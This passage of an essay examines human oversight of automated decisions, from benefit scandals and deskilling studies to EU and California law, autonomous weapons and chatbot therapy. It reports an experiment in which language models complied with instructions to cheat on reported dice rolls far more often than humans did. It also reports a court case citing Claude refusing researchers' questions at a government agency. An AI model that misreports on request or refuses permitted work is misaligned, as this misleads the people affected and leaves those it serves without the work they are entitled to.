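Green's deeper objection is that offices install a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, which is true of some checks but not others. A caseworker may not know whether a 30% risk of fraud should be 20%, but she can see that the program has confused two people with the same name. Catherine Taylor, the Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance, needed someone to notice that kind of mistake.

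Keeping a person in the decision sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores reports of child neglect and abuse, staff overrode many of its errors. They could consider the report itself as well as the score.

Even useless review can make a bad program look safe. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the city's police chief blamed the investigators and said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but they had not chosen the system. Green would instead require an agency to justify its choice of program in writing, show evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval before using the program. People would still have to read that justification critically, but only once and with time to think,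 rather than hundreds of times a week.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to remain good at the job. The best-known evidence that people may lose their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres began using AI on some days to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

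Romańczyk thought overreliance on the AI was partly to blame (Rogelberg, 2025). But the doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients seen before and after also differed slightly, though the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

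A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
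| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so perhaps they had never relied on it.

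The evidence that doctors lose skill is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. But even a temporary loss would matter for human review, because a reviewer works beside the machine every day, as the Polish doctors did. Patients may still be better off overall if their doctor uses AI, since a pooled analysis of 20 trials found that it raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. The loss of skill matters when the machine is switched off or misses something.

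### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can affect people's honesty as well as their skill. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the numbers they reported for ten rolls of a die, one cent for a 1 and up to six cents for a 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others left it to a program. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

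- About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they wrote the exact rules that the program would follow.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the program.
- About 15% were honest when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

People using the dial could ask for profit and let the program lie to get it, without telling it to. Similarly, an official who sets a program to recover as much money as possible may cause it to accuse honest people, even though he might never order a clerk to do so.

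The clerk might also have refused. In two further tasks, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. Replacing a clerk with a model therefore removes an informal safeguard. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced compliance most, but someone who wants the model to cheat is unlikely to add one.

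The most anyone could earn in the dice task was 60 cents, so the experiments are weak evidence of how officials behave when people's homes are at stake. Machines are also not always the cause of the bad behaviour. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from human agents as from machines in the dice task, and only slightly less from human agents in a task about tax. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an older experiment in which people choosing a human agent to divide money tended to choose the one who would give away least. Its own result was that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people behaved about as generously when a partner had chosen to delegate to a language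 model as when the model had taken over at random. The danger seems to come mainly from vague instructions and obedient agents, both of which are easier to get with machines.

### Whether moral judgement needs practice

Some philosophers fear that people who delegate will also become worse at moral judgement. Aristotle thought that we become generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when, much as we learn a craft by doing it. Shannon Vallor drew on this tradition in 2015 when she warned of "moral deskilling". She argued that people need moral skills to become wise, and may not develop them if machines take over the activities in which they practise. She also thought that technology could improve moral skills if people designed it to do so.

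Others have applied Aristotle's idea to office work. A manager deciding whom to hire, or a bank employee deciding whether to trust a borrower, has to weigh one person's circumstances. If programs take over these decisions, the manager may get less practice at weighing such things anywhere, including at home. This is an objection from principle, because it applies even if the programs are fairer than the people they replace. The loss of practice harms the people who no longer decide and, through them, everybody who depends on their judgement.

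People have given up many skills without much loss. Few of us can navigate by the stars or find a square root by hand, and most of us don't miss it. Giving up a skill does little harm when we only wanted its product and can easily tell if the machine goes wrong, as when a calculator's screen goes blank. But people need moral judgement to notice that a program is treating someone unjustly and to decide what the program should aim for, so if they lost it, they might not notice that anything was missing.

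A better reply is that people have many other chances to practise moral judgement. Hardly anyone has sentenced a burglar, yet many people become wise by raising children, caring for parents and falling out with friends. Many office decisions already require little judgement. A benefits clerk who reads amounts off a table would lose no moral practice if a machine did this instead. A claimant could also fairly object to getting worse decisions so that her caseworker can practise.

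The argument is stronger for people whose judgement others will later rely on. A young magistrate learns from minor cases before she hears serious ones. If a program decides all the minor cases because they are easy, the court may run short of people who can decide the hard ones or check the program. Nobody seems to have measured whether moral judgement suffers in this way, and the colonoscopy studies can't show it because spotting a polyp is a very different skill.

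### Three benefit systems

Three governments have shown what can happen when the human step disappears or loses its meaning.

Australia's welfare agency compared the earnings that claimants reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two disagreed, an officer used to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2016, an automated scheme known as Robodebt largely removed this step. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and asked for money back unless the person could show that the average was wrong. If a man earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, the average made it look as if he had earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming.

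The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Claimants began to complain publicly within months, and tribunal members rejected some of the debts in 2017. The agency accepted those rulings in the individual cases but kept the method, so review on request helped some of the people who asked for it without changing the program. The agency stopped using it only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

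In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority began using a model in 2013 to pick out applications that seemed likely to contain errors or fraud. An official then reviewed each one. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Parents whom the authority suspected of fraud, sometimes over a small mistake in a form, had to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros.

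The government at first counted about 26,000 affected parents and has since recognised many more. The model was only one cause. The law was harsh, and officials had begun treating whole groups of parents as suspects before the model existed. A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament gradually uncovered what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021. Throughout, the model could put a family in a queue for review, but only a person could take away the family's money.

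In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. When records did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and treated a late or missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

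When the agency later reviewed the fraud findings, it concluded that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 the system had made alone were wrong. Of the roughly 22,600 in which employees had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but a human step that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard. Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after a lawsuit in federal court. A sampling audit would have been much faster, since a random check of 20 automatic findings would have turned up 17 mistakes on average.

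### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time, and an agency can calculate how much before it buys a program. In the example of the million claims, the model flagged 16,900 people at the stricter setting. Spending half an hour on each file would take 8,450 hours, or about five full-time reviewers for a year. An agency that hires only one reviewer is choosing to spend about six minutes on each file, regardless of its policy.

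She also needs information the program did not have. If she sees only the score and the data behind it, she can do little more than repeat the calculation less accurately. She should be able to read the original documents, find out why the program picked this person, and call the claimant or an employer. Green mentions evidence that people use a program's advice better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing it. This takes longer, but it also produces a record of how often the program changed the reviewer's mind.

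Reviewers must be able to overrule the program in practice as well as on paper. Some offices require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each disagreement with the program. This may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier. An agency could ask for written reasons in a random sample of agreements too. It should also compare the number of overrides with the program's known error rate. In the same example, 59% of the flagged people were honest, so reviewers who upheld 95% of the flags would leave at least 9,000 honest people under suspicion. The agency should expect frequent disagreement here because the program only selects files for a closer look, though Green is right that a program which needs constant correction should not make decisions. When reviewers keep finding the same mistake, one of them must also be able to get the program stopped.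 Nobody did so when Australians won their cases at the tribunal.

Finally, reviewers have to keep the skill they are supposed to apply. After the Polish study, experts called for doctors to practise regularly without AI and for hospitals to monitor their performance, according to The Decoder. A benefits agency could give each reviewer a few cases a week without the program's output. It could also mix in invented files with wrong recommendations, as airports test security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 100 such files, the agency can learn before any claimant does that they miss most of the mistakes they are there to catch.

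## Decisions that law reserves for people

Lawmakers who want to reserve a decision for people can forbid machines to make it alone, or forbid them to take any part in it. Most laws on automated decisions only forbid machines to decide alone. Lawmakers also have to settle what a person must do for a decision to count as their own. How long a rule should last depends on the reason for it, because improvements in machines can answer an objection about competence but not an objection of principle.

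### The European right

France adopted both kinds of rule in 1978, in one of the first data protection laws. Officials and companies could not base a decision that assessed someone's conduct solely on an automated profile of that person. Courts could not base such a decision on a profile even in part.

The EU extended only the milder rule to its members. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A company relying on the contract or on consent must still let the person put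 her case to a human and contest the result.

Europe's data protection authorities recognise human involvement in a decision only if it is more than a token gesture. Under their guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The lawmakers' reasons were mixed. When the European Commission proposed the forerunner of Article 22 in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, which is a reason of principle. Two years later it added that officials may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate their responsibility. The GDPR's preamble also mentions errors and discrimination, which better machines could reduce. The exception for consent makes more sense if the right exists to respect the individual than if it exists to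 protect self-government.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what "solely" means when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and got only a general account. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision.

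Under the ruling, advice that people nearly always follow counts as replacing their judgement, however the two companies describe it in their contract. The ruling does not specify how strong the influence must be. A bank whose staff overruled one low score in five might persuade a court that they were making the decisions, even if they did so only for customers they knew.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. An applicant could then no longer object that the bank has staff who could read her file.

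Britain had already gone further. It inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and in 2025 Parliament replaced the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided they tell her, and let her put her side, contest the result and have a human intervene. A general restriction remains only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or ethnic origin. A decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement".

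For most decisions, therefore, Britain no longer requires a person to be involved beforehand, but lets people request a human review afterwards. This suits a lawmaker who sees human involvement as a way of correcting mistakes, but gives little to someone who thinks she was owed a human decision.

### Oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help to decide who gets public benefits. It requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, but does not forbid the system to decide alone. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

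The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras in a station. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The stated purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is mostly a concern about competence, because a system that posed no such risk would need no overseer. The Act's preamble gives a different kind of reason for courts. AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", with no condition about error rates. A preamble guides how the articles are interpreted but imposes no duty.

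These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU who buys a program to rank applicants has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 14 of the AI Act.

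### Dismissal in California

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947), which applies from 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, and that an employer who "primarily relies" on one must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer must not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act does not define "primarily relies".

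National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the employee's file may find that he was on legally protected leave, in which case the employer cannot use the report to dismiss him.

But the act does not guarantee that the reviewer will open the file. In June the bill required her to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted version lets her corroborate the decision with either other evidence or the data that the system used. If she reads only the timecards, she will see the same absences that the program detected and agree with its decision.

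The committee's reasons were almost all about the systems' competence. It wrote that the systems often learn from biased data, can miss the complexity of human behaviour, and often make inferences that people cannot follow. In one of its examples, cameras in delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and the drivers lost bonuses. The bill's supporters also cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input.

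The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, sounded more like Weizenbaum. "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around," he said in a statement from his office. But a union can waive the act's protection in a collective agreement, which would be odd if human control were the act's only purpose. The waiver makes more sense if the protection is a benefit for workers, which they may exchange for something they value more.

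Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new act protects only employees, so it does little for a self-employed driver whose app closes his account. Business groups opposed even the narrower version because they expected compliance costs and lawsuits over small mistakes. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. Once someone shows that an automated system was involved in a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

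### Refusing medical treatment

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Several states passed laws in 2024 and 2025 to stop AI from refusing coverage at this stage, but the laws' wording differs in important ways.

| State | What the law forbids | May a machine contribute to a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Making an algorithm the sole basis for refusing, delaying or changing care | Yes, alongside other grounds |
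| Arizona | Refusing care unless a medical director has reviewed the case individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation | Yes, as one source among several |
| California | Letting AI refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Yes, but a doctor or another qualified clinician must decide |
| Texas | Using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly" | No, though it may help with administration and detecting fraud |

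All four states let machines approve treatment, so their rules restrict only refusals. Such rules make sense when the machine's owner saves money on every refusal. They also suit a lawmaker who cares mainly about mistakes, since a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

California also requires an insurer's program to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. This rule partly addresses Susienka's objection to judging people by statistics about others, although any prediction about a patient still depends on what happened to other patients.

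Reserving a decision for a licensed professional leaves open whether her employer may overrule her with a machine. Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) adds that lawyers may not fully hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Illinois has gone further in psychotherapy, restricting what AI may say to a patient as well as what it may decide.

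### The decision to kill

Once activated, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot chooses the target. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI. A landmine is similar but cruder, since the person who laid it does not know who will step on it.

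The argument from dignity is that nobody should die because a machine classified them as a target. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote to the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack both morality and mortality and should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a soldier killed by another soldier was at least killed by someone who could have considered sparing him. The argument from right reasons also applies here, because even when someone poses a threat that justifies killing him, a machine cannot kill him for that reason.

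The dignity argument has to explain how autonomous weapons differ from other weapons that kill people unseen. A gunner who shells a hill ten miles away never sees the people on it, and the shell cannot consider them. Defenders can answer that the gunner chose that hill at that moment and could have refused to fire. With an autonomous weapon, the last human choice may come hours earlier and concern only a type of target. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A commander who sends a weapon against a single known tank for five minutes has made a choice much like the gunner's, but one who sends it to hunt armed men across a city for a week has not. Because objects have no dignity, the argument also has little force against weapons that attack only objects, such as the guns warships have carried since 1980 that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

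Unreliability is a separate objection. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to take feasible precautions, and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The standard for distinguishing civilians from combatants is fairly clear, because investigators can often establish later whether a dead man was a fighter. Excessive harm is harder to define. There is no agreed way to weigh the destruction of a bridge against the lives of the family living beside it, so testers can't simply count the machine's mistakes. Tests are also a weaker guide to how a machine will perform in war than in medicine, because an enemy who learns what the machine looks for will try to deceive it.

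The American roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in 2010. He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also does not feel the anger a soldier may feel when a friend dies. Arkin had reason to doubt that soldiers set a high standard, since fewer than half the troops in a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He claimed only that such robots might one day do better than people, not that they already existed.

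If Arkin is right, anyone who objects solely on grounds of dignity has to accept additional civilian deaths. Suppose that soldiers kill ten civilians in every 100 attacks and that machines would kill six. Most people would find it hard to tell the families of the other four that a human decision was worth it, particularly since the civilians don't get to choose between soldiers and machines. But a government may order more attacks if machines make them cheaper and keep soldiers safe. In 200 attacks, the machines would kill 12 civilians, two more than the soldiers would in 100. Arkin's argument therefore depends on how many attacks governments would order, as well as on how the robots would perform.

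The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These two prohibitions roughly correspond to the two objections. The first would cover fewer weapons as engineers made them more predictable, but the second would apply however well the weapons worked.

### The talks in Geneva

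States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols limit mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, having given a group of government experts a two-year mandate. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts are to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed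 an opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had supported a call to negotiate an instrument the month before.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The countries most able to build such weapons can therefore prevent a ban under this treaty, however many others want one.

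The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically reserves the decision to kill for a person. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

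The US military began using the Claude models of the American AI company Anthropic in 2024, but in early 2026 the two sides fell out over contract terms. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to allow any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February, its chief executive defended each exclusion with a different kind of argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

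He objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of competence. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making its systems more reliable, and he also wanted oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist. If engineers supplied all this, that part of the statement would give Anthropic no reason to keep refusing. People who oppose such weapons on grounds of dignity therefore cannot count on the company to remain an ally.

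Amodei opposed mass surveillance for a different reason. He called it "incompatible with democratic values" and did not suggest that Claude would be bad at it. He objected that powerful AI could combine scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of anyone's life. A more accurate system would make that picture better, so this objection gets stronger as the machine improves.

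The Pentagon's reply was about who sets the limits. *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces a post in which the Secretary of War wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

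The Pentagon's argument is also one of principle, but the principle is an elected government's authority over its suppliers. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another contractor. The argument also does not rebut his point about reliability, because an elected government can have every right to use a weapon that does not work well enough. As long as no treaty forbids autonomous weapons, "every lawful purpose" can include them.

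Amodei had also said in an interview that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would refuse an illegal order, and that a fully autonomous force might contain nobody to refuse. Making the weapons more accurate would not solve this problem. Building machines that refuse illegal orders might help, but the military would then have to accept that its weapons might disobey.

The Pentagon treated this possibility as a danger. On 3 March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allowed it to exclude the company's products from its contracts. A federal court in California ruled against one version of the designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing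 to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared loss of life if it refused during an operation. The judges found that fear reasonable and did not require hostile intent by Anthropic. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the request was still pending on 10 November. The appeal concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so the ruling does not settle whether a machine should decide to kill.

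### The value of a signature

An organisation can satisfy many of these rules by having a person approve whatever the machine proposes. In 2023 ProPublica reported that in two months doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Each refusal had a doctor's name on it, which could satisfy a law that requires only a doctor's decision. Cigna responded to the report by saying that the system sped up payments for routine tests and did not deny anyone care.

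In war, too, people can approve a machine's recommendations with little review. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and said its analysts made independent checks. If the source was right, a ban on weapons that attack without human approval would not have covered these strikes, because a person approved each one.

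Vague words such as "meaningful" and "primarily" allow this, but precise requirements can be just as easy to satisfy. California employers must give a dismissed worker a notice stating that a human being reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. A manager can honestly sign that notice after spending a minute confirming that the program reported the timecards accurately.

The Court of Justice used a better test in the SCHUFA case by looking at what the bank did with the score. A regulator could apply it to an insurer by asking how many of the computer's refusals the doctors reversed last year and how long they spent on each file. If they reversed almost none, the program may just have been very good, so the regulator could then send a random sample of 200 refusals to doctors who have not seen the program's answer. If those doctors would have approved 40 of them, the insurer's doctors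 were not making the decisions they signed.

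## A case worked through: psychotherapy by machine

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist trained in psychoanalysis, proposed in 1966 that computers could relieve the shortage of therapists in mental hospitals. He and two colleagues had written a program that, like ELIZA, held typed conversations. They thought the program needed more work before any clinic used it, but they expected that a computer shared among many terminals could one day handle several hundred patients an hour. They wrote that the human therapist would keep his job because he would help design and run the system.

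At 300 patients an hour, a single therapist supervising the system would have twelve seconds for each. In practice, the program would have replaced the therapist, since it would decide what to say to almost everyone. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, the astronomer Carl Sagan was among those who believed in cheap automated therapy for all. Weizenbaum called the idea obscene.

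### Cure and lobotomy

McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. Surgeons performed this operation on tens of thousands of people in the 1940s and 1950s, cutting connections in the front of the brain. Many patients became calmer, but many also lost their initiative and much of their personality. Weizenbaum asked what the patient and the surgeon each lose through such a cure.

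Weizenbaum feared that machine therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects. He compared them to surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some detachment, but he thought that nobody should encourage a patient to regard *himself* as a mere object, and that a computer therapist would necessarily do so. He believed the resulting image of what it means to be human would do too much harm to human culture.

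McCarthy replied in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. So both men rejected treatments that remove symptoms by damaging the person. McCarthy also thought that work on a computer therapist was premature, and he had no program to recommend. He wanted to know whether trying to make one would be immoral if researchers tested it for benefits and side effects, as they would a medicine.

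The comparison with lobotomy is weak as a prediction of harm. Lobotomy permanently damages the brain, and relatives could see the result. Weizenbaum feared a less visible change in what patients might believe about themselves, and he offered no evidence that it would happen. A man who recovers by typing to a program might conclude that his grief was a fault in a mechanism. But few people call antidepressants obscene, even though a man who recovers by taking one might conclude the same thing.

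The comparison works better as a warning about what doctors measure. Lobotomy spread without controlled trials, partly because quieter patients were easier to look after. Doctors could make a similar mistake about a chatbot if they ran a trial that counted only symptoms. McCarthy's medical testing would prevent this only if somebody looked for the right side effect. It would also miss harm to the wider culture, which would affect people who had never used the program.

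### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau at Dartmouth College published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They describe it as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The chatbot, Therabot, uses language models that the researchers adapted using examples of good therapy sessions. They advertised on Meta's platforms and recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

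Therabot prompted participants to talk for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. Participants used the app for about six hours in all, and said they trusted it and worked with it about as well as patients do with human therapists.

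These percentages overstate what the program achieved, because people on the waiting list improved too. On a 27-point scale of depression, scores fell by about 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 without it, so roughly half the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so it could not test that comparison. It also could not show whether the therapy itself helped or any attentive conversation would have had the same effect.

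Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). A software company's blog post, *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, counts 15 occasions when staff stepped in because of suicidal thoughts and 13 when they corrected medical advice the chatbot was not supposed to give. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* repeated the researchers' warning that such systems can become dangerous in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

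That much supervision would be hard to provide for everyone who needs help. Jacobson says there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If one clinician supervised Therabot for 1,600 people like those in the trial, she would have to step in about 420 times in eight weeks, or roughly ten times per working day. She could perhaps manage that, but she would have to find those moments in 9,600 hours of use. Even if she read ten times as fast as people chatted, she would need 960 hours, and she works about 320 in eight weeks, so software would have to choose which conversations she saw.

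### Comparisons with therapists, books and ChatGPT

Later trials compared chatbots with stronger alternatives than a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, to weekly group therapy led by a psychologist, or to a waiting list. The table gives their average anxiety scores, on a scale from 0 to 21.

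| | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Kai did better than group therapy mostly because the students in group therapy became more anxious. Kai's users improved by less than one point. The groups had about 20 members and did no better than the waiting list for anxiety, so they were a weak comparison. Kai's users could also get help at any time, while the groups met once a week. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, says nobody suffered serious harm.

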